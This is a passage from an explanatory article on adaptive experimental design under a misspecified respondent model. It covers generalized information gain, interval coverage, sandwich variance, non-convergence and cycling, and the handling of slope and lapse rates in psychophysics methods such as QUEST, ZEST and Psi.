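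| | Penalty with the right model | Extra penalty from the wrong model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't ask | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Ask once | 0.97 | 0.45 | 1.42 |
| Ask twice | 0.94 | 0.56 | 1.50 |

Asking twice is more informative in Blackwell's sense, and it helps a questioner who has the right model. It hurts a questioner with the wrong model, mainly because 16% of the time both answers are misleading, and she then gives the shopper's real preference a probability of only 1.2%. Unlike the permanent harm with the line through the origin, this harm is temporary, because after several dozen answers the correct ones usually outnumber the misleading ones by enough to make her confident of the real preference.

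Iqbal and Rainforth divide the expected loss in the same way, into the loss of an ideal analyst with the same data and the extra loss from the analysis people actually use. More information can't increase the ideal analyst's loss, but it can increase the extra loss by more than it reduces the ideal analyst's. For problems with finitely many possible truths, they also prove when more information is guaranteed not to hurt. The expected loss has to be a concave function of the correct posterior, so the loss at the average of two posteriors is never lower than the average of their losses.

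Callahan and Catanach (2026) show in *On the Misinformation in a Statistical Experiment* that when the model or the method of inference is wrong, the experimental designs ranked as most informative can amplify bias and lead to confident but incorrect conclusions. The usual axioms for measuring an experiment's usefulness, including Blackwell monotonicity, fail in these cases. They propose more general axioms and prove that expected generalized information gain satisfies them, because it penalizes errors of inference. They also derive a second measure that penalizes errors in the model.

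Catanach and Das (2023), in *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification*, define the generalized gain. In the notation used here, it is

$$\text{EGIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{p^*(\theta,\,y \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{p(\theta \mid y, x)}{p(\theta)}\right]$$

where *p*\* is the true joint distribution of traits and answers, and the fraction compares the working model's posterior with its prior. Replacing *p*\* with the model's own joint distribution gives the usual expected information gain. The usual measure therefore averages over the answers that the model expects, while the generalized one averages over the answers that people really give.

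Unlike the usual measure, the generalized one can be negative. A negative value means that, on average, the update moves beliefs away from what a correct analysis would conclude. In the shopper example, the usual measure gives 0.53 bits for one question, while the generalized measure gives −0.42 bits. Suppose the questioner could instead ask a question that shoppers answer correctly 70% of the time, and her model has this rate right. Both measures give 0.12 bits for this second question. The standard procedure would therefore choose the first question, which is misleading, while a procedure that used the generalized measure would choose the second.

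Nobody knows *p*\*, so Catanach and Das suggest calculating the generalized gain for several plausible alternatives to the model, or measuring how much that gain changes when the model changes slightly. They tried the second approach when choosing an additional sensor reading for a simplified model of an F-16. This sensitivity varied by a factor of about four between designs, much more than the expected information gain did. An engineer could therefore make the design considerably more robust by giving up a little expected information.

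### What theorems guarantee about adaptive intervals

Even when the respondent model is correct, adaptive questioning makes it harder to say how confident to be in an answer, because a posterior that is right on average can still be wrong for particular people, as in the dispute over adaptive surveys. When observations are independent and come from the same source, this problem disappears in the long run, by the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. As data accumulate, the prior's influence fades, and a 95% Bayesian interval contains the true value 95% of the time, whatever that value is.

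Du, Nair and Janson (2025), in *Bernstein-von Mises for Adaptively Collected Data*, prove that the prior also fades when earlier answers influence later questions. The posterior approaches a normal distribution around the standard estimate, with variance

$$\sigma^2 (X^\top X)^{-1}$$

where each row of *X* describes one question. This is the version of σ²/Σ*x*² for several unknowns, and again it contains no answers. Their main theorem requires information to keep accumulating about every combination of the unknowns, including the one that the questions reveal least about. It also limits how far the best-measured combination can run ahead. The prior may fade very slowly. In efficient algorithms for choosing among options with unknown payoffs, the least promising options get so few trials that the relevant information grows only with the logarithm of the total.

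Correct coverage also requires stability, which means roughly that the mix of questions settles into a pattern that doesn't depend on luck. Du and colleagues simulated a case where stability can fail. The procedure splits two batches of 10,000 trials between two options using Thompson sampling, which chooses each option with the posterior probability that it is better. If one option is clearly better, the first batch shows which, and the split of the second batch is predictable. If the two are equally good, luck in the first batch determines the split, however large the batches are. The 95% intervals for the difference between the options had the right coverage except when that difference was close to zero, where they contained the true value too often for some differences and too rarely for others. Du and colleagues warn practitioners not to treat either Bayesian or standard frequentist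 intervals as having guaranteed coverage.

All of these theorems allow the prior to be wrong but assume a correct likelihood. The answers must follow a linear model with normal noise of known size or, when the questioner chooses among separate options, one of a family of distributions that includes yes-or-no answers and counts. In the example of the line through the origin, where the likelihood is wrong, always observing at *x* = 1 satisfies every condition that Du and colleagues place on the questions, including stability, yet the intervals miss the best-fitting slope for the range.

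### The sandwich variance

Statisticians have a standard correction for intervals that come from a wrong model. With *n* answers, the usual posterior variance is approximately *V*⁻¹/*n*, where *V* measures how sharply the log-likelihood falls on either side of the best-fitting parameter, averaged over the answers. The correction replaces it with

$$\frac{V^{-1}\, D\, V^{-1}}{n}$$

where *D* measures how much the slope of the log-likelihood at that parameter varies from answer to answer. People call this the sandwich variance because *D* sits between two copies of *V*⁻¹. If the model is correct, *D* equals *V* and the formula reduces to the usual one. If it is wrong, the two can differ, and *Variational bagging* (2025) explains that Bayesian intervals then generally lack the right coverage, even with unlimited data. Coverage can be arbitrarily far from the advertised level, according to *A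 comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020).

For the line through the origin, the sandwich variance is

$$\frac{\sum x_i^2 e_i^2}{\left(\sum x_i^2\right)^2}$$

where *e* is the difference between an answer and the fitted line. Unlike the posterior variance, this formula uses the answers. With σ = 0.1 and 100 observations at random positions, the posterior's standard error is about 0.017 and the sandwich gives 0.028. The sandwich is larger because it counts the line's misfit as well as the noise.

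With 100 observations at *x* = 1, both formulas give 0.010. The line fits perfectly there, so the answers differ from it only by noise. The correction therefore widens the interval around 0.75, which is already in the right place, and leaves the adaptive interval around 1 unchanged.

A wider interval would still have the wrong centre. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) advises that the sandwich estimator is unlikely to help when the model gets the average answer badly wrong, because the estimate converges to the wrong parameter. The statistician David Freedman pointed out in *On the So-Called "Huber Sandwich Estimator" and "Robust Standard Errors"* (2012) that if the model is nearly correct, the usual standard errors are too, so the correction is unlikely to help much then either.

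*Misspecified regressions with mixed regressors* (2026) notes that the sandwich is accurate for questions drawn at random but overstates the uncertainty for questions fixed in advance. If the 100 observations above were at fixed, evenly spaced positions, the misfit would be the same in every repetition of the study. The estimate would then vary only because of the noise, and the smaller figure of 0.017 would be right.

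### Stopping too soon or too late

If the procedure stops once it reaches a required precision, overconfidence also makes it ask too few questions. In the straight-line example with σ = 0.1, reaching a target standard error of 0.02 takes 75 evenly spread observations but only 25 at *x* = 1, so the adaptive procedure stops sooner with a worse answer. A stricter target of 0.01 doesn't help, because the procedure then makes 100 observations and the best-fitting slope is 25 reported standard errors from its estimate instead of 12.5.

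The session can end even sooner if the user only wants to know whether the slope is above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the 1.96-standard-error rule typically stops the procedure after about four observations, with 95% confidence that the slope is above 0.9.

Iqbal and Rainforth simulated a related problem, in which a manufacturer inspects a shipment to convince a sceptical buyer. The two share a model of how defects arise, but the buyer is more pessimistic and accepts only if at least 80% sure that the shipment is good. One inspection policy stopped as soon as the manufacturer had enough evidence for its own decision. It made fewer than 15 of the 30 permitted inspections on 73% of shipments, and the buyer accepted fewer than 1% of them. Its average loss was 0.65, compared with 0.52 for random inspections that used the full budget. A policy of the same type that had to use all 30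 inspections reduced the loss to 0.41. The manufacturer's model was not wrong here, but the simulation shows that losses can rise when a computer stops gathering evidence by its own standard instead of the one that decides the outcome.

In an adaptive exam, a wrong model can cause premature stopping even if the estimate is right on average. Suppose the tester assumes that every item has a discrimination of 1, while the true value is 0.75. As before, he always sets the difficulty equal to his current estimate, and there is no guessing this time. If early luck makes that estimate too high, the next items are too hard and the test-taker fails more than half of them. But the true response curve is flatter than the assumed one, so she fails fewer than the tester would expect for items that far above her ability. He therefore makes only three quarters of the necessary correction, and early errors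 linger. In a long test, the estimate's variance compares with the reported one as

$$\frac{\text{actual variance}}{\text{reported variance}} \approx \frac{1}{2r-1}, \qquad r = \frac{\text{true discrimination}}{\text{assumed discrimination}}$$

provided that *r* is above ½. Here *r* is 0.75, so the actual variance is twice the reported one. A tester who stops at a reported standard error of 0.2 asks 100 items, but the actual standard error is about 0.28, and his 95% intervals have only about 83% coverage. He would have needed about 200 items to achieve the precision he reports. In a long fixed test with every item at her true ability, the reported variance would be right despite the wrong discrimination, so adaptive selection is what causes the overconfidence.

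The same formula shows that a wrong model can also make the tester underconfident. If the true discrimination is 1.5 and he still assumes 1, the actual variance is half the reported one. His 95% intervals contain the true ability about 99% of the time, and he asks 100 items when 50 would have been enough. More generally, *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (Koers, Szabó and van der Vaart, 2023) shows that intervals from a wrong model can be too narrow or too wide, depending on the true distribution of the data.

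Underconfidence affects which questions the procedure asks, as well as how many. If the questioner in the shopper example assumed that people name their preferred product 60% of the time and the real figure were 90%, she would expect to gain only 0.03 bits from asking, but the generalized gain would be 0.20 bits even with her wrong model, and 0.53 with the right one. An adaptive procedure would rank this question below the one with 70% accuracy, whose expected gain is 0.12 bits, even though this question is better.

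## Can it fail to converge, however many questions it asks?

The procedure can fail to converge to the right value in at least four ways. The estimate can settle on a wrong value, as it does for the test-taker who guesses. It can stop short of the right value because the amount each answer moves it shrinks too fast. The procedure can continue forever without asking the question that would reveal its error. The estimate can also swing back and forth without ever settling. The first three can happen even when the respondent model is correct.

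### Why the adaptive exam usually works

Chang and Ying (2009), in *Nonlinear Sequential Designs for Logistic Item Response Theory Models*, proved that an adaptive exam finds the test-taker's ability if the one-parameter model is correct and the pool has an item of every difficulty. The exam first gives harder and harder items until the first wrong answer, or easier and easier ones until the first right answer, because a record of only right answers has no finite best estimate. It then estimates ability by maximum likelihood, which picks the value that makes the answers so far most probable, and gives an item of exactly that difficulty. As the number of items *n* grows, the estimate converges to the true ability and its variance approaches 4/*n*, the lowest possible even for an examiner who knew the ability in advance and always gave the ideal item.

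The proof compares the actual number of right answers with the numbers the model predicts at the true ability and at the estimated ability. The prediction at the estimated ability always equals the actual number, because maximum likelihood defines the estimate that way in this model. The prediction at the true ability can differ from the actual number, but each new question changes the difference by zero on average, whatever the earlier answers were, and the difference becomes negligible relative to the total information collected. The gap between the two predictions therefore becomes negligible on the same scale.

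This agreement means that the estimate can't climb without limit. If it did, the test-taker would get items far above her ability and solve almost none of them, while the estimate would imply that she solves at least half. Once the estimate is confined to a finite range, the two predictions can agree only if the estimate approaches her true ability.

The fair-game step requires a correct model. A test-taker who guesses does better than the one-parameter model predicts at her true ability, so her "winnings" keep growing and the argument no longer holds. Chang and Ying prove similar theorems for items that differ in discrimination and guess rate, but these theorems require both values to be known for every item.

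### Steps that shrink too fast

These theorems also require every item's discrimination to stay between two fixed limits. An item's Fisher information peaks at *a*²/4, where *a* is its discrimination, so an examiner who maximizes information will prefer the highest *a* available. But a highly discriminating item is informative only if its difficulty is very close to the test-taker's ability. If *a* = 1,000 and the item is 0.1 logits too easy, she is practically certain to solve it, and her answer reveals almost nothing about her ability.

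Chang and Ying construct an exam in which the *k*-th item has discrimination *k*³. The ability estimate starts more than 2.64 logits below the true ability, and the test-taker fails a long run of opening items, which lowers it further. She then answers every later item correctly. Each correct answer raises the estimate, but only by a small step because the item's discrimination is high. Once the estimate is above its starting point, the step after item *k* is at most about 1/*k*², and these steps add up to a finite distance. After 13 wrong answers, for example, the estimate can never rise more than 0.07 logits above its starting point. It stays more than a logit too low forever, even though the model is correct and she answers every later item correctly.

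The probability of this sequence is positive but extremely small. The second item alone has a discrimination of 8 and is more than 2.64 logits too easy for her, so she would fail it less than once in a billion attempts. The example therefore proves that the theorem needs its limit on discrimination, but gives little indication of how often an exam would fail this way. Chang and Ying also give a more general reason to expect trouble. After *k* items, a typical estimate is off by about 1/√*k*. At the ninth item this is a third of a logit, which is far too large an error for an item with a discrimination of 729. They leave open whether the estimate would converge if discrimination grew more slowly than √*k*.

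Discrimination that falls towards zero is also fatal. If the *k*-th item has discrimination 1/*k*, the total information can never exceed

$$\frac14\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k^2} = \frac{\pi^2}{24} \approx 0.41$$

which corresponds to a standard error of about 1.56 logits, even for an endless exam. Real item pools have neither problem in this extreme form, since nobody writes items of unlimited discrimination. Chang and Ying's practical advice is to save the most discriminating items for late in the test, when the estimate is good enough to aim them.

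### Does maximizing information find the truth?

Paninski (2005), in *Asymptotic Theory of Information-Theoretic Experimental Design*, gave conditions under which the posterior concentrates on the true parameter when a procedure maximizes expected information gain. The main conditions are that the possible parameter values form a closed and bounded set, the probabilities of the answers change smoothly with the parameter, the prior gives some probability to every neighbourhood of the truth, and every wrong value can be distinguished from the truth by some question. Under somewhat stronger conditions, the procedure is eventually at least as precise as one that draws its questions at random from any fixed distribution. Kujala (2016), in *Asymptotic optimality of myopic information-based strategies for Bayesian adaptive estimation*, considered Paninski's proofs incomplete and supplied new ones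 under weaker conditions. The new proofs also cover procedures that always obtain at least a fixed fraction of the largest available gain.

Kujala argues, roughly, that information gains cannot stay large forever. If we divide the possible parameter values into finitely many small groups, there is only a finite amount to learn about which group is right, so the largest available gain must shrink towards zero. But if two clearly different values both remained plausible, some question would distinguish them and still offer a substantial gain. The posterior must therefore concentrate on one value.

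Paninski also gives examples in which the procedure fails to converge even though the model is correct. In one, a person has two unknown thresholds, one on the left half of a scale and one on the right. Suppose that crossing the left threshold changes the chance of a "yes" from 50% to 90%, and crossing the right one changes it from 50% to 70%. Because each change is a sudden jump, a well-placed question about the left threshold always gives about 0.15 bits of information, however precisely the procedure has already located it. A question about the right threshold never gives more than about 0.03 bits. The procedure therefore always chooses questions about the left threshold and gets no information about the right one, whereas random questions would eventually locate both.

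One remedy is to limit the precision. If the left threshold could take only 100 values, the procedure would eventually have nothing left to learn about it and would start asking about the right threshold. But identifying one value in 100 takes up to 6.6 bits, so at 0.15 bits per question this would typically take more than 40 questions.

In another of Paninski's examples there are infinitely many separate unknowns, and the procedure keeps moving on to new ones without querying any of them often enough to converge. He suggests mixing in some questions not chosen for how informative they are, at a rate that falls over time. He expects this to restore convergence in many cases without slowing the long-run growth of information.

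### The question that looks worthless

Kujala's argument guarantees that a procedure will not forever ignore a question that is informative under the model. The guarantee does not cover a question that is informative only about the model's own error. Question 2 in the earlier two-experiment example by Ma and colleagues is such a question, because the model fixes its average answer at zero and leaves only θ, the average answer to question 1, to be learned. If the prior variance of θ equals the noise variance σ², question 1 is worth 0.5 bits at the start, 0.024 bits as the thirtieth question, and 0.0007 bits after a thousand answers. Question 2 is always worth zero bits under the model, so a greedy procedure, which looks only at the next answer, always asks question 1.

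Suppose the true average answer to question 2 is 2σ. Four answers would average about four standard errors away from the model's prediction, which would be strong evidence that the model is wrong, but the procedure never collects them. Planning several questions ahead wouldn't help, because under the model no number of answers to question 2 would reveal anything about θ.

Asking a neglected type of question even occasionally can help a great deal. In another example by Ma and colleagues, the model assumes that two types of question have the same unknown average answer, but the true averages differ by 2σ. If a share *w* of the questions are of one type, each answer adds an average of 2*w*(1 − *w*) units of evidence against the model. This is zero if the procedure asks only one type and reaches its maximum of 0.5 if it asks both equally often. If one question in ten is of the neglected type,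 it is 0.18, more than a third of the maximum. Ma and colleagues' system, which uses such evidence to determine when to reject a model, gives exploration a weight of 0.10.

### Where beliefs and questions support each other

Economists have studied a similar problem for decades. A firm that sets prices to maximize profit also learns about demand from the resulting sales, so its beliefs shape its data. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, describe the points at which such a process can come to rest. In the notation used here, let *q*(*x*) be the share of questions of type *x*. The best-fitting parameters are those that minimize

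$$K(q,\theta) = \sum_x q(x)\, D_{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,m(x,\theta)\big)$$

This is the earlier definition of the best fit, with the design distribution in place of the target distribution. A Berk–Nash equilibrium is a mix of questions *q* together with a belief such that

1. the belief gives probability only to parameters that fit best on *q*, and
2. every question that appears in *q* is one that the procedure, given that belief, would choose.

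Esponda and Pouzo's second condition is that the agent's actions maximize its expected payoff, but the idea also applies to other rules for choosing. They prove that if behaviour converges, it converges to such an equilibrium. In *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021) narrow the possible limits to uniform equilibria, in which the choice is optimal under every best-fitting belief, not just one.

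In the exam with the guessing test-taker, the estimate settles 0.69 logits too high, at a Berk–Nash equilibrium. With true-or-false items there is no equilibrium, so the estimate keeps climbing.

Beliefs can be wrong in equilibrium even if the model is correctly specified. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, consider a firm whose sales are α + β*x* plus noise, where *x* is its advertising. Its profit is sales minus *x*²/2, so the best choice is *x* = β. Suppose α and β are both 10, but the firm believes they are 26 and 8. It advertises at *x* = 8 and expects sales of 90. Average sales really are 90, so nothing seems wrong to the firm, but its average profit is 58 instead of the 60 it would earn at *x* = 10.

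To separate the effect of advertising from baseline sales, the firm would have to vary its advertising. But as its beliefs settle, it varies its advertising less and so gets even less information. Kaji and colleagues show that this happens for a broad class of rules that respond smoothly to beliefs. For almost every true parameter to which their conditions apply, the estimated slope is certain to converge to a wrong value. Their companion paper, *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026), extends the result to firms that value what they will learn, as long as they discount the future at all.

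These results are a warning about systems in which each question must also serve another purpose, such as making a sale. They don't cover a procedure that chooses questions purely for information, because such a procedure would deliberately vary *x*.

### An estimate that never settles

Beliefs eventually converge if the model is correct, though not necessarily to the truth, but they may never converge if the model is wrong. Nyarko (1991), in *Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles*, showed this for a seller with two possible prices. In Esponda and Pouzo's numerical version, a seller can charge 2 or 10, and would sell an average of 34 or 2 units, respectively. She assumes that demand is a straight line, which is harmless with only two prices, but she considers too narrow a range of lines to include the true one. If she always charges 2, the best-fitting line predicts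 sales of 10 units at the higher price, for a revenue of 100 instead of 68, so she switches. At a price of 10 she sells only 2 units, and every line that fits this predicts more revenue at the lower price, so she switches back.

The same can happen to a procedure that chooses questions only for the information they provide. Suppose a film service assumes that every customer loves either comedies or dramas, and starts with even odds. It describes one film at a time and asks whether the customer would watch it. The service assumes he says yes to four in seven films of the genre he loves and to one in seven of the other genre. A yes to a comedy multiplies the odds that he is a comedy lover by 4, and a no halves them. For a drama, a yes divides those odds by 4 and a no doubles them.

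The most informative film always comes from the genre he seems not to love. For example, when the odds are 16 to 1 that he loves comedies, asking about a drama has an expected gain of 0.038 bits and asking about a comedy 0.032. Suppose he actually likes both genres equally and says yes to half of all films. While the odds favour comedy, the service asks about dramas. Each yes divides the odds on comedy by 4 and each no only doubles them, so on average the odds move towards drama. Once they favour drama, the service asks about comedies, and the odds move back. Every answer changes the odds by a factor of at least two, so the estimate can never settle.

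Asking half the questions about each genre is a Berk–Nash equilibrium here. With that mix, both hypotheses fit equally well, and at even odds the two kinds of question are equally informative. In the long run the service asks about each genre half the time, but its belief doesn't stay at even odds. About 24% of the time, it is at least 94% sure of one genre or the other. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, show that the frequency of past actions is key to predicting how such learners behave, and derive equations for how that frequency evolves.

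A stronger desire to learn can make cycling more likely. Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack (2017), in *Active learning with a misspecified prior*, gave a seller like Nyarko's a third, intermediate price at which both of her hypotheses predict the same profit. An impatient seller eventually chooses it and stays there, because it looks like the safest option when she is unsure and the resulting profits give her no reason to change her mind. A sufficiently patient seller never chooses it, because she expects to profit from finding out which hypothesis is true. Instead, she switches between the outer prices forever. An information-maximizing questioner resembles the patient seller, since it avoids uninformative questions whenever an informative one is available.

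Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack considered the objection that the seller would notice the cycle and reconsider her model. They replied that any sequence of profits is possible under her model, so a Bayesian need not reject it, and that their results can also be read as predicting what happens before she tests the model. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) cites work by Lanzani showing that even a concern about misspecification can itself cause cycles if it grows or shrinks with experience.

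Beliefs and actions can still converge when the model is wrong. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2021) proved that they converge in a class of problems where both can vary continuously and a single number summarizes the beliefs. In these problems, small changes in belief lead to small changes in action, whereas the film service has to jump from one genre to the other.

### What this means for a session of 30 questions

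Most of these results describe what happens as the number of questions grows without limit, so a proof of convergence offers little reassurance about a short session. Even under Chang and Ying's ideal conditions, the standard error after 30 items is about 0.37 logits.

A wrong model can also make convergence too slow to be useful. Suppose the exam's model sets the discrimination of every item to 1, and a lucky start leaves the estimate one logit too high after 10 items. If that value is right, 20 more items reduce the error to about 0.33 logits on average. If the true discrimination is 0.25, they reduce it only to about 0.76. The estimate still converges to the true ability, but getting the error down to 0.33 would take roughly 800 items, more than any exam has.

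The blind spot is different because it doesn't depend on how many questions are asked. In Ma and colleagues' two-question example, a greedy information-seeking procedure avoids question 2 from the first choice onward, so it misses the error in short sessions as well as long ones.

Cycling also causes errors early, because a session usually ends before anyone could see the estimate swing back. If the film service stops as soon as it is 95% sure, or after 30 questions at the latest, about two sessions in three end with the service confident that the customer loves one genre and not the other, when chance determined which genre it chose.

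## What happens in perception experiments when the assumed observer is wrong?

An eye clinic testing a small child may have time for only about 30 trials, so vision researchers have a practical reason to measure how much a wrong respondent model matters. They usually do this by simulation. They fit psychometric functions to real people's responses, have a computer answer as those people would, and compare the procedure's estimate with the threshold they gave the computer.

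### How QUEST, ZEST and Psi choose a stimulus

QUEST, which Andrew Watson and Denis Pelli published in 1983, treats the threshold as the only unknown. The experimenter supplies the slope, guess rate and lapse rate. After each answer, the computer sets the next stimulus at or near the threshold that now seems most probable. ZEST, from 1994, uses the mean of the posterior instead of its peak for both the next stimulus and the final estimate. Both procedures test near the estimated threshold as a shortcut to informative trials, without calculating expected information gain.

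Psi, which Leonid Kontsevich and Christopher Tyler introduced in 1999, estimates the slope as well and picks each stimulus to maximize expected information gain. The experimenter still fixes the guess and lapse rates. For example, *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures* ran Psi in simulations with a lapse rate of zero.

| Procedure | Unknowns | Usually fixed in advance | Next stimulus |
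|---|---|---|---|
| QUEST | Threshold | Slope, guess rate, lapse rate | Near the peak of the posterior |
| ZEST | Threshold | Slope, guess rate, lapse rate | Mean of the posterior |
| Psi | Threshold, slope | Guess rate, lapse rate | Most informative about both unknowns |
| Psi-marginal | Threshold, slope, lapse rate | Guess rate | Most informative about the unknowns of interest |

### Assuming the wrong slope

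*Efficient estimation of stereo thresholds* (Serrano-Pedraza, Vancleef and colleagues, 2020) measured the smallest difference between the two eyes' images (disparity) that people can see as depth. The 260 participants, aged 4 to 61, had to find the patch that stood out in depth among two or four places on a 3D screen. Each did 80 to 120 trials, and 215 gave usable curves.

The researchers describe each curve by its spread, the inverse of its slope, which measures how much stronger the stimulus must get for performance to rise from just above chance to just below the ceiling. Individual spreads ran from 0.03 to 3.5 log units, so going from near-guessing to near-perfect answers takes anywhere from a 7% increase in disparity to a 3,000-fold increase, depending on the person. Age explained almost none of the variation. Some of it is probably measurement error, because the researchers' staircase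 can give spreads close to zero when trials are few, but no single slope comes close to describing everyone.

The effect of assuming a wrong slope was tested on simulated observers with known curves, using 2,000 sessions of 30 trials for each assumed spread. Assuming too steep a curve generally did more harm than assuming one that was too shallow. It pushed the estimated threshold up when there were two alternatives and down when there were four. Assuming a far too shallow curve also increased bias and scatter.

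The exam with the wrong discrimination helps to explain the asymmetry, since early errors linger there too when the assumed curve is too steep. If *r* is the true slope divided by the assumed one, the same reasoning gives, for a long session with every stimulus at the current estimate,

$$\frac{\text{variance with the assumed slope}}{\text{variance with the true slope}} \approx \frac{r^2}{2r-1}$$

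Assuming half the true slope (*r* = 2) raises the variance by a third, and assuming 1.8 times the true slope nearly triples it. If the assumed slope is twice the true slope, the formula no longer holds, because the error shrinks more slowly than one over the square root of the number of trials.

Serrano-Pedraza and colleagues then looked for the best slope to assume for a whole population. They gave simulated observers the thresholds, slopes and lapse rates of their real participants and tried 19 assumed spreads, from the 5th to the 95th percentile of those measured. They ran almost 2.7 million simulated sessions for the two-alternative task alone. Spreads between the 60th and 80th percentiles gave the best results, which means assuming a curve shallower than most people's.

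Their criterion for "best" was the smallest product of average bias and standard deviation. Overestimates for some people can offset underestimates for others in the average bias, so a clinic that follows the advice can expect to be about right for its patients as a group but may still be wrong for a patient with an unusual slope.

They also compared ZEST, using the recommended slope, with six procedures that treat the slope, and in some cases the lapse rate, as unknown. ZEST generally had the lowest bias and scatter. With four alternatives and no prior knowledge of slopes, the Psi procedures overestimated thresholds by 38–45% after 20 to 30 trials, while ZEST was off by about 0.2%. A few dozen right-or-wrong answers contain little information about the slope, so a procedure that has to estimate it is at a disadvantage early on. By 200 trials, the bias was negligible for all the procedures.

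Serrano-Pedraza and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours ZEST, because the same participants supplied both its fixed slope and the simulated observers. But ZEST also did best in the two-alternative task with a single typical observer whose spread was 1.0, even though it assumed a spread of 1.7. In a short session, a wrong fixed value can therefore work better than a model flexible enough to include the right one. The researchers recommend the more flexible procedures when nobody knows how slopes vary in the population.

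### One careless answer

A lapse distorts the threshold estimate most on an easy trial. Suppose there are two alternatives, the model assumes a 2% lapse rate, and an observer gets a strong stimulus wrong. Her threshold is the stimulus strength at which she is correct 75% of the time when attentive. If it is far below the strength of this stimulus, the error has a probability of 1% under the model. If it equals that strength, the probability is about 25%. The error therefore multiplies the odds of the higher threshold over the lower one by about 25, and it takes about a dozen correct answers at the same strength to undo this. If the model assumed a 20% lapse rate, the error would multiply the odds by only 3.

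*Psychophysics with children* measured the effect in 70 children aged 6 to 9 and 19 adults, who judged which of two patterns of dots moved faster. One pattern always moved at 1.5 degrees per second, and the threshold was how much faster the other had to move for a person to be right 70.7% of the time. Everyone did the task with QUEST, with a simple staircase, and with a non-adaptive method that used five preset speeds. Children made more mistakes than adults on very easy trials that the researchers included to detect inattention.

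Among the 70 participants with usable data, QUEST's estimate (the peak of its posterior) averaged 1.75 degrees per second. The researchers then fitted a new psychometric function to the same answers, letting the slope vary and allowing λ, the drop in the ceiling, to be as high as 10%. The average estimate fell to 0.93 degrees per second.

To find out which estimate was more accurate, they simulated an observer with a threshold of 0.97 degrees per second, modelled on one of the youngest children, and ran each method 2,000 times at each of several lapse rates. Even without lapses, QUEST's estimate was 0.19 degrees per second higher than the refitted one, largely because of the slope QUEST assumed. At a lapse rate of 40%, the gap was 2.57 degrees per second, more than twice the threshold.

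| Trials placed by | Rise in the refitted threshold when the lapse rate goes from 0 to 25% |
|---|---|
| QUEST | 0.19°/s |
| Staircase | 0.18°/s |
| Five preset speeds | 0.26°/s |

After refitting, lapses harmed the QUEST data slightly less than the non-adaptive data. They should have harmed it more if QUEST's choice of trials had been the main problem. The respondent model therefore did more damage here when QUEST used it to interpret answers than when QUEST used it to choose trials. Interpretation is also the only one of these two uses that a researcher can correct after the session.

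The result may not carry over to every use of QUEST, because the researchers modified the procedure. They added random jitter to each speed it suggested and replaced suggestions outside the permitted range with random speeds. Refitting still helped when they replaced the very easy trials with ordinary ones, but the jitter remained and spread the trials over a range of speeds. A version that tests only at its current estimate would leave less information for a later fit.

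The participants' refitted thresholds were lower with QUEST (0.93) than with the other two methods (about 1.2), and no simulated lapse rate reproduced this pattern. Perhaps preset speeds were too easy or too hard for some participants, who then lost motivation. The difference between the youngest children and the adults was 0.8 degrees per second, about four times the effect of a 25% lapse rate, so inattention is unlikely to be the only reason young children do worse.

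### When the answers say nothing about lapses

In an influential 2001 paper, Felix Wichmann and Jeremy Hill recommended estimating the lapse rate along with the threshold after the experiment, and reported that this left the estimates essentially unbiased. Nicolaas Prins of the University of Mississippi repeated the simulations in the 2012 paper *The Psychometric Function and the Lapse Rate* and found substantial bias in both threshold and slope. Prins found that the bias was worst when an adaptive method had placed the trials, and that estimating the lapse rate afterwards could even increase it.

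*Oh, that pesky lapse rate*, part of the documentation for the Palamedes Toolbox, a software package that Prins co-wrote, shows the cause with an example. A simulated observer who never lapses does 3,000 trials, divided equally among five stimulus strengths. Even at the strongest, she gets only 85% of trials right, well below her ceiling of 100%. Curves with ceilings of 100%, 93% and 90% therefore fit her answers about equally well, and each implies a different threshold. The posterior for the lapse rate ends up only slightly narrower than the prior.

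The trials in that example were not adaptive, but the original Psi procedure creates the same situation. When the lapse rate is fixed, every plausible threshold predicts the same near-perfect score on a very strong stimulus, so Psi calculates that presenting one would provide almost no information. The same problem occurs in Ma and colleagues' two-question example, where the procedure never selects the question that would expose the model's error.

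Prins's answer, in 2013, was psi-marginal. It makes the lapse rate λ one of the unknowns, but before comparing stimuli it adds up the posterior over all values of λ:

$$p(\theta, \sigma \mid \text{answers}) = \sum_{\lambda} p(\theta, \sigma, \lambda \mid \text{answers})$$

The method then picks the stimulus that should most reduce the uncertainty of this summed distribution. It therefore gathers information about lapses only when that helps to determine the threshold θ or the slope parameter σ.

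For example, suppose an observer gets 85% of medium flashes right, and two explanations are equally likely. Either her threshold is high and she never lapses, or it is low and she answers 30% of trials at random. Both predict 85% on the next medium flash, so another one would not help distinguish them. On a very bright flash, the first explanation predicts 100% and the second 85%, so the bright flash would give an expected 0.08 bits of information about the threshold. A procedure that fixed the lapse rate at zero would calculate an expected gain of zero for the bright flash.

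Prins points out that a procedure designed to measure the lapse rate for its own sake would waste many trials on very strong stimuli. The experimenter can also set psi-marginal to treat the slope as a nuisance parameter. In Prins's simulations, this made the threshold estimate more precise and the slope estimate less precise.

Bak and Pillow (2018), in *Adaptive stimulus selection for multi-alternative psychometric functions with lapses*, extended the idea to tasks with more than two possible answers. Their model allows for an observer who favors some answers during lapses, such as someone who tends to press the left button when not paying attention. It also includes failing to answer as a possible response. They used recorded answers from macaque monkeys judging motion to simulate what would have happened if the method had chosen the stimuli. It needed far fewer trials than random selection,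 which suggests that allowing for lapses need not cancel the savings from adaptive selection. However, the answers came from ordinary sessions, so the test couldn't show whether the monkeys would have behaved differently under adaptive selection.

### Curves that rise and then fall

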